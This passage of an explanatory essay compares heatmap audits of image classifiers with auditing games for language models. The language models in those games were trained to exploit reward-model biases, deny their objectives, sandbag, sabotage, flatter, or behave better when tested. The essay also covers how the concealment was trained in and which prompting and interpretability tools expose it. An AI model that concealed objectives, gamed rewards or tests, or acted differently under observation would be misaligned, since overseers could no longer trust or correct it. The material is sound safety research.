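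Modular addition also provides a real counterpart to the letter and contrast networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and others found that similar networks can learn a different procedure for the same task. These networks average the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies closer to the centre the farther apart the two points are, so the score for an answer becomes roughly

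$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other on the circle, the first factor is close to zero and that frequency contributes almost nothing. In the clock procedure, the score does not depend on $a - b$. The two kinds of network can be told apart by comparing their scores for different values of $a - b$. Accuracy would not distinguish them, because other frequencies compensate for the weak one and both can answer nearly every question correctly.

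### From a cue to parts of a network

Nobody has an account this complete of how a large network uses a cue like the horse tag, though several methods connect cues with particular neurons.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) extends LRP to single *channels*, groups of neurons that apply the same detector at every position in the picture. LRP normally passes the scores of all channels back to the pixels together. Concept relevance propagation keeps one channel's score, sets the others in its layer to zero and continues backwards. Suppose a "horse" score of 10 divides into 4 for one channel and 6 for the rest. The ordinary heatmap would mix them, but the channel's own heatmap might show that its 4 came entirely from the tag. The auditor then has a specific channel to test. The heatmap doesn't prove that the channel matters,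 since its scores come from the same kind of calculation as the original heatmap.

SemanticLens matches neurons to words. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect the image patches that activate each neuron most and pass them to a second model that places pictures and words in a common space. An auditor can then type "watermark" and get the neurons whose patches lie closest to that word. They note that earlier researchers had found such neurons more or less by chance.

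This search needs a suspected cue, but SemanticLens can also help find unsuspected ones. As with SpRAy, the algorithm narrows the search and people name the cues. For the ImageNet label "ox", SemanticLens listed neurons that were important to the output but matched none of the expected concepts. People looked at those neurons' patches and identified an Indian person, a palm tree and a watermark.

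Dreyer and colleagues then tested the ox cues with artificial pictures without an ox. Pictures with one cue rarely confused the network. When a picture combined an Indian person, a cart and palm trees, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. A real ox picture still scored higher than one of these in about 91 per cent of random pairings. This is good evidence that the output depends on the combination. But the researchers changed the pictures, not the neurons, so the test does not show that the cues affect the output through the neurons they named.

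In language models, researchers draw *attribution graphs*, which trace how internal features contribute to one another and to the next word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and others at the AI company Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to what Craver asks for, because changing a named part produced the predicted change in the answer. But the graphs describe a more readable substitute model that only approximates the original, and the researchers got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

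### Removing a cue from a trained network

If somebody has found the part of a network that carries a cue, removing that part should remove the network's dependence on the cue. Anders and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One was to train the network further with the cue added to pictures of every label, so that it no longer predicted any of them. In the test with coloured digits, some networks had classified only about 10 per cent of test images correctly when every image was coloured. After the extra training, they did almost as well on these images as on the usual mix. On ImageNet, the method clearly helped with the Chinese characters on cartons and with the jigsaw outlines. The same amount of extra training without the added cues did not have this effect.

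The other way leaves the weights alone and inserts a filter between two layers. Let $a$ be the activity of a layer, $v$ a direction of length 1 that separates pictures with the cue from pictures without it, and $z$ the average activity for pictures without it. The filter replaces $a$ by

$$a' = a - \big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)\,v$$

For example, a layer might have only two neurons, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $a = (10, 5)$ and $v \cdot z = 2$. Then $v \cdot a = 10$, which exceeds $v \cdot z$ by 8. The filter subtracts $8v = (4.8, 6.4)$ and leaves $(5.2, -1.4)$, whose component along $v$ is 2, the same as for an average picture without the cue.

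In the mannequin-head example described earlier, adding the direction $v$ to other pictures lowered the correct label's score from 0.91 to 0.48, and the filter raised it back to 0.87. This recovery is not evidence of what $v$ represents, because the filter removes any amount of $v$ added before it, whatever $v$ stands for.

Anders and colleagues checked this with heatmaps, which gave mixed results. In a collection of faces, a network used shirt collars as a cue for "male". The filter reduced its reliance on collars in pictures of men, but also on uncovered ears, which often appeared in the same pictures. In some pictures of women, the filter made the collar more important. It also lowered the network's overall accuracy. With the shawls, every picture with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, and a filter at a deep layer mostly suppressed the stole.

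The filter removes only the cue if everything else the network uses lies at right angles to $v$, which was clearly not the case here. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) had a similar problem with a watermark of Chinese characters. It found a set of directions that separated watermarked pictures from others with an AUC of 0.909 and subtracted their contribution from the prediction, but these directions also carried some legitimate evidence.

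### When changes inside the network mislead

Copying activity from one input to another can produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a change along one direction may produce that answer by activating a *dormant pathway*, a route to the output that the network does not normally use.

An example with three neurons shows how copying activity between pictures can mislead an experimenter. Let $x$ be 1 if a picture has the tag and 0 if it does not. The first neuron equals $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, but if it were active, it would add twice its value to the output. The third equals $x$ and adds its value to the output, so it alone produces the network's ordinary response to the tag. An experimenter takes an untagged picture, with activity $(0, 0, 0)$,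 and copies in the value along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ from a tagged picture, with activity $(1, 0, 1)$. The result is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The output is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the same as for a tagged picture, so the experimenter concludes that the network stores the tag in the first two neurons. In fact, the copied value depended on the tag only through the first neuron, and it changed the output only by activating the second, which is never active in ordinary use.

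Makelov and colleagues ask for further evidence that the network uses the direction, but they do not reject the technique. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied in 2024 that sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition. In the three-neuron network, at least, the mistake is easy to detect, because setting the first two neurons to zero leaves every answer unchanged.

An intervention can also find neurons that affect the model's answers but have nothing to do with the cue. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other questions also had almost no effect, because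 the values were nearly the same whatever the question. The model needed something these neurons supplied, but there was no sign that it was knowledge about any particular capital. The matching control for a suspected tag neuron is to copy in its value from another picture that also has a tag.

Yavuz also tested questions that take two steps to answer, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Copying the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character made one model answer "Simba", and four of the 12 were enough. For some questions, two groups of neurons with none in common could each change the preferred answer. This is a small study by one author, on models with at most 1.7 billion weights, but it shows why finding neurons that produce an answer does not mean that only those neurons can.

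*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found the same lack of uniqueness more systematically. Several circuits (sets of internal parts and connections) each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. A single circuit could be interpreted in several ways, and several algorithms matched the network's internal activity equally well.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Their search penalised any overlap with a circuit it had already found. It found two sets of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500, and each set did the task perfectly with everything else switched off. The sets shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance,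 though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

Chen and others conclude that both circuits are at work whenever the model does the task. This is harder to establish than the existence of two circuits, because a search that can switch 32,500 connections on or off may assemble a circuit that the full model does not use. In 2020, Vivek Ramanujan and others showed that a network with random weights contains subnetworks that classify ImageNet pictures well without any training. Chen's own results are also puzzling, because removing the first circuit from the full model lowered its accuracy to 46 per cent, slightly below guessing, although more than nine-tenths of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit had been doing the task on its own, the model should still have been able to do it.

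The paper's figures for three important connections show how back-ups can hide dependence:

| Connections removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8 to 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3 to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

An auditor who tested the connections one at a time would dismiss all three. This result is odd and worth repeating, because the three form a single chain from input to output, and removing any one of them breaks the chain. With two removed, the model chose the wrong name more often than the right one, which means the rest of the network was pushing the output toward the wrong name and had not simply lost the information.

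In a Clever Hans audit, an auditor who finds neurons that carry the tag and shows that silencing them removes the shortcut has found a working part of the mechanism. That part may not be the only one, so to claim the whole mechanism, the auditor would also need to show that no other route carries the tag to the output.

### When dependence is enough

An engineer may reply that she doesn't need to know the mechanism to get a classifier that recognises horses. Once she knows that it depends on the tag, she can remove the tags from the training pictures and retrain it. This would fix the classifier whether it was the letter network or the contrast network, because neither letters nor contrast in the corner would predict the label any longer.

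The reply is right if she can retrain the model, find and remove every instance of the cue, and test the new model on pictures from another source. Many of the image and hospital cases meet these conditions. A hospital can crop out the metal tokens, or stop marking moles with ink before photographing them, and measure whether the errors go away.

Interventions alone are not enough when the auditor can't retrain the model, for example because her employer bought it. She then has to guard against the pictures it will get wrong, which differ between the two networks. Interventions also fall short when nobody can edit the cue separately, as with race in X-rays, or when the shortcut has a back-up that will take over once the known cue is gone. In these cases a partial mechanism can be worth the effort even if it isn't unique, because she can use it to predict failures on untested inputs, though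 she would still have to test those predictions on real inputs.

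## Language models given a hidden objective on purpose

A language model continues a text one small piece, or *token*, at a time. A chatbot is a language model trained to write the assistant's side of a conversation. The organisers of an auditing game train a hidden objective into such a model, so they know what an audit should find, just as experimenters know which cue they planted in an image model.

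The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and others, many of them at Anthropic. Their model's objective was to get high scores from flawed *reward models*. A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's answers, based on examples of what people preferred. Developers then adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the reward model has a fault, such as giving recipes a higher score when they contain chocolate, the chatbot may learn to exploit it.

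### How the objective was trained in

Marks and others trained the model in three stages:

1. The model learned from made-up documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models like chocolate in recipes of every kind, and they mark down answers about health that recommend seeing a doctor.
2. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases in its answers.
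3. A last round trained it to deny the objective when questioned.

The objective itself included concealment, because one of the 52 biases was that reward models give very low scores for admitting that this kind of training can distort a chatbot's behaviour.

To test whether the model had learned more than a list of habits, the developers held back five biases that the documents described, never rewarding the model for exploiting them during the later training. The model exploited them anyway, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

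The model might instead have learned from the documents that AI assistants behave in these ways, without aiming at a high score. In a second test relevant to this possibility, the developers showed the model news articles, one of which described a new preference, and attributed the preference either to a reward model or to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer. The model's tendency to favour the reward model's preferences over the others' grew by 11 percentage points during training, which is modest support for a general objective.

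In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. (A *model organism* is a model that researchers give a known fault in order to study it.) Their model also exploited the held-back biases, but the test with news articles showed only a small effect, well within the uncertainty. Training the model only to imitate high-scoring answers made it exploit the rewarded biases more and the held-back ones less than before. To get an objective that generalised, the researchers had to train on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called *direct preference optimization* (DPO).

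### Four teams and one model

Four teams then investigated the original model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. They had to report any concerning behaviour and its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model text and read its output, and did not find the objective.

The winning teams used searches of the training data, unusual ways of prompting the model, and sparse autoencoders, which are explained below. Their success does not show how much each method contributed. All three teams could read documents that described the biases outright, so comparing them with the fourth team cannot separate the benefit of seeing inside the network from the benefit of seeing the data. For example, an auditor who notices chocolate in a recipe for onion soup can search the data for chocolate and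 find a document that explains the objective behind it, without knowing anything about the network's internal activity.

Two techniques that use only prompting could also reveal information about the model's biases. In *user persona sampling*, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, in the hope that the concealment training covered only the assistant. In *third-person sampling*, the model completes a statement about why an assistant behaves strangely. Sheshadri and colleagues report that these techniques revealed such information in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples from the original model, respectively. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 or 25 samples for a 95 per cent chance of at least one revealing text, and would then have to recognise it. Their example of a third-person prompt also mentions the chocolate, so the auditor must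 already have noticed a symptom. In the replication, both techniques revealed almost nothing after the concealment training.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activity of a layer as a sum of a few *features*, chosen from a long list of directions. If $a$ is the layer's activity, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $s_i \ge 0$ its strength, then training looks for directions and strengths that make

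$$\Big\lVert a - \sum_i s_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i s_i$$

small. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activity. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activity $(3, 4)$, and the available directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first two directions together reproduce the activity with strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third reproduces it alone with strength 5, so the SAE uses that one. If that direction is active mainly on text about chocolate, a researcher can call it a chocolate feature.

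A feature, like a highlighted region on a heatmap, comes without a name. A person or another language model proposes one after reading the texts on which the feature is most active. In the game by Marks and others, the SAE had been trained on the made-up documents, so those texts included descriptions of the biases. An auditor of someone else's model might not have an SAE trained on such documents.

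The replication used an SAE trained on ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues examined the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turns and found one that responded whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by writing needless decimal places. The same feature responded to the made-up documents. In the original Llama model, it had responded mostly to chemistry and technology, and sometimes to machine learning. The researchers already knew the objective when they picked out this feature, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether it would have helped a team that didn't. This finding resembles SpRAy's rediscovery of the horse tag.

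### The objective and the computation behind it

To win the game, a team has to state the model's hidden objective. It does not have to explain how the network detects a recipe request, retrieves the matching bias and adds the chocolate. A team can give a complete answer by reading about the biases in the training data, without examining any neurons.

The feature in the replication may be part of the mechanism. Sheshadri and colleagues write that it suggests a common mechanism behind the different behaviours, but they report no test in which they switched it off. Lindsey and others ran this kind of test in their 2025 work on attribution graphs. In a model with this kind of objective, features for reward-model biases were active at the markers that open each turn of a conversation, and suppressing such features removed the odd behaviour in example prompts. This kind of intervention identifies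 a working part of the mechanism, but it does not explain how the network selects the bias that fits a given request.

### Auditors that are themselves language models

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the task to *agents*, language models that use tools over many steps. An investigator agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved the game of Marks and others in 13 per cent of attempts, and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. The success rate rose to 42 per cent when another program ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings.

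If agents succeed independently, the chance that at least one of $k$ agents finds the objective is $1 - 0.87^k$, which is 43 per cent for four agents and 75 per cent for ten. With ten or more agents, a rate of 42 per cent would mean either that the agents tend to fail together or that the combining step discards some correct answers.

In one published example, interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommends bottled water too often. The agent confirmed this in ordinary conversation, by asking the model suitable questions and seeing the recommendations. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and *semantic search*, which finds training documents by meaning instead of exact wording, were "key to winning" the game. However, the developers had used the same game to improve the agents, and they warn that this may make the results unrepresentative.

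Two other agents had different tasks. One detects a suspected behaviour by building a test for what a researcher specifies, and in 88 per cent of runs its test separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

### Secrets and the first words of an answer

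Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared internal tools directly with ways of prompting. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret and deny having it:

- The *Taboo* model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it.
- The *user gender* model answers as if it knew the user's gender.
- The *side constraint* model obeys an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as a request to reply in Polish.

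A smaller language model acted as auditor and had to guess the secret from one exchange, with or without the output of an extra technique. The most effective prompting technique was *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the assistant's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the audited model continues.

One internal technique was the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activity into a list of likely next words, as if it were the last layer. Another was an SAE, and to find its informative features, the researchers multiplied each feature's average activity by $\log(1/d)$, where $d$ is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which it is active. A feature with an average activity of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores $5 \times 0.69 = 3.5$. A feature with an average activity of 2 that is active on one token in a thousand ranks higher, with a score of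 $2 \times 6.9 = 13.8$.

When the auditor's prompt asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user persona sampling succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the gender and side constraint models. The internal tools also improved on the plain exchange, but by less. No method worked well for the Taboo model. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret at that moment, so its activity may contain no sign of the secret.

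The internal tools helped in most cases on ordinary prompts, where the model does use its secret. They gave no benefit on the untrained version of the model, apart from a small one for the side constraint model, which could already decode some instructions before training. This comparison with a clean model, a control that many heatmap studies lacked, shows that the useful information came from the training.

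The auditors' task was easier because they knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender there were only two possible answers. The researchers also concede that a person or a capable model might discover these secrets by talking to the model for longer, which makes it hard to prove that the special techniques are necessary.

### AuditBench

A single model organism can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery, but others appear only in certain contexts. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

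The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version of the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and the other on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the behaviour appeared. They then trained each version to conceal the behaviour, again in two ways. An automated interrogator collected answers in which the model admitted the behaviour, and another model rewrote them to remove the admission. Under *imitation*, the model learned only from the rewritten answers. Under *Kahneman–Tversky Optimization* (KTO), it also learned to avoid the originals. Combining the fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two of concealing them produced 56 models.

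In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before the concealment training, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts, compared with about 9 per cent for models trained on conversations. KTO reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent, respectively.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each run it named up to ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target model and tools, for a total of more than 11,000 runs.

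| Tool besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, persona sampling or text completion; the auditor writes the prompts | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated interrogator | 30.9% |
| Steering the network towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling; a second model writes the prompts | 51.6% |
| Persona sampling; a second model writes the prompts | 53.2% |
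| Text completion; a second model writes the prompts | 58.0% |

In text completion, the target continues a plain text outside any conversation. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the network's activity, as Anders and colleagues did with the mannequin's head. The three best tools need no access to the network's interior, but they go beyond simple questioning because a second model writes many varied prompts and collects the results.

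Whether internal tools helped depended on how the target was trained. The next table averages over five of these tools: two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity.

| How the target learned its behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Up 6.7 percentage points |
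| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

The models trained with conversations and KTO were the hardest for every method. No tool raised the success rate on them by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training most resembles how a future model might acquire a hidden objective, and they advise testing tools on models trained in many ways.

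These results also help explain why Anthropic's agents got so much from interpretability tools. The target model in the earlier game had learned about its biases from documents, and models trained that way were the easiest targets in AuditBench. The earlier agents could also search the training data.

### Evidence that the auditor could not use

In two cases, a tool led the agent to a behaviour that it usually missed. With chat alone, the agent discovered in 1 of 16 runs that the model opposed AI regulation. SAE features about governance and regulation led it to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. But the SAE wasn't necessary, since the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

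The other case was the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. Under persona sampling, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared the model's answers to users from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. None of the internal tools helped. Changing the user's stated employer is an intervention on the input, so the agent confirmed that the model's praise depends on the stated employer.

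Often, however, a tool produced relevant evidence and the agent still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and describe three causes. One is that the agent may not use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it, yet the same technique performed best of all when a second model wrote the prompts automatically.

Tools can also distract the agent. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. Agents that read Petri's conversations questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with some behaviours. Agents with it recognised the models that defer to users even when the users are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 with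 chat alone. But they recognised the models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, against 60 with chat alone.

Lastly, evidence can point to the right area without suggesting the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that fits only the test cases. The agent had SAE features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Cardozo and colleagues found something similar in images, where a trained detector could use information in heatmaps that people could not see.

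### When questioning is not enough

In comparisons of this kind, an apparent gain from an internal tool may come only from better questioning if the auditor can learn the behaviour from conversation alone. *Pando* (2026) tries to prevent this error by using models that explain their decisions truthfully, models that give no explanation and models that give a false one, and by comparing every internal tool with questioning on the same budget. Questioning did at least as well as any internal tool when the explanations were truthful, but gradient-based attribution added information when they were missing or false.

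Questioning can also fail completely when the auditor doesn't know what to ask about. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to serve the interests of a particular party under certain conditions. Five prompting techniques detected nothing when the auditors did not know who that party was, even if they knew the conditions that triggered the behaviour. The test used 30 completions for each technique and model, and zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent, so a much longer search might find something.

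### The auditors knew that something was there

Auditors in an auditing game know, or can guess, that the organisers have hidden something, so they keep looking after ten unremarkable conversations, when an auditor of an ordinary model might stop. In AuditBench, nine wrong predictions don't lower the score if the tenth is right, so the success rates are a poor measure of false alarms. The target model may also have unintended faults from its original training, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that these complicate the scoring.

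One remedy is to include models with nothing to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately score below their ability unless the user supplies a password. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The team that built these models could also submit harmless ones designed to look suspicious, so auditors who called every model a sandbagger would lose. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation alone was not enough to identify the sandbaggers.

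Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time. However, the saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they were doing, and the researchers claim only that their audit can catch a model that sabotages openly.

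### Traces of a short training

Most of these models learned their behaviour in a short round of extra training on narrow material. Julian Minder and others showed in 2025 that such training leaves traces in a network's activity even on unrelated text, and that the traces reveal what the training was about. Tools that examine a network's internal activity may therefore succeed by picking up these traces, which would not work for an objective that developed gradually.

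Cywiński and colleagues encountered this problem. In an earlier draft, they trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations, and the internal tools worked unrealistically well on the Taboo model. They then added at least ten unrelated examples for every example with the secret. AuditBench also lists short, narrow training as a limitation, and uses varied methods partly for that reason.

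The bias can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that narrow training can damage a model so badly that tools fail on it when they would work on an undamaged one. Some of the *Pando* models had learned a hidden rule for answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. One of them produced no explanation when asked to explain a decision. The researchers retrained 80 of these models with DPO, which restored much of their general ability. The logit lens's usefulness to an agent trying to recover the rule increased most in the models whose general ability improved most. Across 19 model organisms from another collection, the correlation between general knowledge and how much the logit lens revealed was 0.76.

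These are correlations, and the training method may affect both quantities separately. But they undermine any simple correction for short training, since it can make internal tools look better or worse. Wang and colleagues recommend moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

$$W = W_0 + q\,(W_1 - W_0)$$

Here $W_0$ are the original weights, $W_1$ the weights after the extra training, and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. With $q = 0.7$, the model keeps 70 per cent of the change. The aim is to choose $q$ so that the planted behaviour remains while most of the damage disappears.

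### Could the auditors have guessed?

Many of the implanted objectives are familiar worries about AI. An auditor who has read about chatbots that flatter users or exploit reward models could list both behaviours before seeing the target. If such a list had 50 entries, including all 14 behaviours in AuditBench, ten random guesses from it would include the target's behaviour 20 per cent of the time. An agent that makes its ten predictions without talking to the target would therefore be a useful baseline. Guessing does not explain all the results, since the agent with chat alone almost never named opposition to AI regulation or favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues defend using reward-model biases in the replication as realistic, because ordinary chatbots are known to exploit such faults by flattering users.

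*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies unexpected answers that ordinary models give to real prompts, rather than implanted behaviours. A program looks for these answers, then edits the prompts to find out what caused them. In 26 of 30 answers, for example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function that produces random numbers. When the program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

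The researchers then asked another language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, an SAE, or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes a network's activity in words. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the two models tested, and this held for predictors from three companies. The first author had led the development of activation oracles, so he had no obvious reason to want this result.

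Karvonen and colleagues suggest that auditing games differ because an implanted secret appears in the network's activity as something foreign to the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that have no reason to be there. The cause of a natural behaviour, by contrast, is usually already in the prompt. The tools' output included both the cause and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions linked the two causally for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

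The predictors could not intervene on the prompt or the network, because that would have meant running the experiment. The result is therefore not evidence against steering or activation patching. It also concerns choosing between hypotheses, whereas defenders of these tools often recommend them for suggesting new ones.

Karvonen and colleagues addressed that defence by examining four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data contained badly translated examples. A language model that received only a description of the behaviour could guess the cause in all four cases. That weakens the claim that the tool was needed, but four cases is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. One of the cases, in which a model plans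 the rhyme of a poem in advance, had been in print since 2025, so the answer may have been in the guessing model's training data.

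## What the shortcut cases license for models whose objectives are unknown

The organisers of an auditing game know the right answer. The developer of a new model does not, because ordinary training may have produced an objective that nobody chose. The shortcut cases look like a hopeful precedent, and the argument from them goes like this:

1. Heatmaps exposed shortcuts in classifiers that had passed their accuracy tests.
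2. A hidden objective resembles a shortcut, because a model that has one can also pass its tests for the wrong reason.
3. Tools that look inside a model will therefore expose hidden objectives.

Both premises are roughly true, though heatmaps led to only some of the discoveries, and edits were needed to confirm them. The conclusion follows only if objectives also meet the conditions that made the image audits work. In those audits, the cue was in the input and appeared in the pictures that people examined, people could recognise it and edit it easily, and the classifier behaved the same whether or not it was being tested.

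### How an objective differs from a cue

A method that scores pixels could find the tag on the horse pictures because the tag was part of the input, but a model's objective is not. Suppose a chatbot praises a weak business plan. It may be pursuing a high score, copying the tone of reviews in its training data, or sparing a user who sounds discouraged. The conversation is the same in each case, so scoring its words can't distinguish these explanations. The input does contain the circumstances that trigger an objective, though. For example, one AuditBench model favoured people who claimed to work at Anthropic, and an auditor could edit the stated employer as easily as the tag.

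Auditors can also look for the objective inside the network, as a feature or a direction. They then have to check that the feature's activity reflects the model's objective and not just the topic of the text, a step that is easy to overlook. A feature for deception may be active when a model deceives somebody, but also when it summarises a novel about a swindler. The image cases had a milder version of this problem, since the garbage-truck watermark was bright in many heatmaps but hardly affected the network's accuracy.

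About one horse picture in five had the tag, so anyone who computed a few dozen heatmaps was almost sure to include a tagged picture. But an objective may affect behaviour only in rare circumstances. If it shows in one conversation in 10,000, an auditor who reads 1,000 random conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and needs to read about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Internal tools could avoid this problem if the network's activity always carried some sign of the objective. Cywiński and colleagues' results with secret-keeping models suggest that it may not, because a model can refuse a question without using its secret.

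A person can recognise a tag at a glance, but a language model has too many features for anyone to read all their labels, even though the labels are in ordinary words. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that its researchers found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Reading 30 million labels at ten seconds each would take nine and a half years without a break. Auditors therefore search the labels for words such as "deception", which requires them to have thought of deception already.

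Of the features of the shortcut cases, the ease of editing inputs has the best counterpart in language models. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, which describes several investigations into misbehaviour by language models, reports that careful changes to the prompt or environment were by far the most effective way to verify a hypothesis. In one case, the investigators concluded without using tools to inspect the model's internals that DeepSeek R1 had been deceptive to stay consistent with earlier behaviour they had constructed for it. They also warn that it can be hard to know what such an edit has changed. Pasting a tag into a picture alters a small patch of it, but telling a model that nobody will grade its answer may reduce the grade's influence on the model or may lead it to treat the prompt as a test.

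Finally, a language model may recognise a test and behave better during it, whereas a horse classifier gives the same answer to a picture whether or not anyone is testing it. Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers can be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Developers have worked most directly on this condition, and some of their results are public.

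### What Anthropic found inside its own models

A *system card* is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Several of Anthropic's cards examine *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers look for directions in the network's activity that represent being tested, then repeat the behavioural tests with those directions suppressed. The table covers the 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

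| Model | Internal finding | What came first | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Representations of being tested | The hypothesis | Suppressing them modestly increased some misbehaviour |
| Mythos Preview | Representations of being tested | The hypothesis | Suppressing them increased deceptive behaviour more than in recent earlier models |
| Sonnet 5 | Activity largely distinguishes tests from real use | The hypothesis, from work on earlier models | None named in the card's summary, which reports modest effects on behaviour |
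| Mythos 5 | Awareness that reckless actions are transgressive | The reckless actions | None named in the card's summary |

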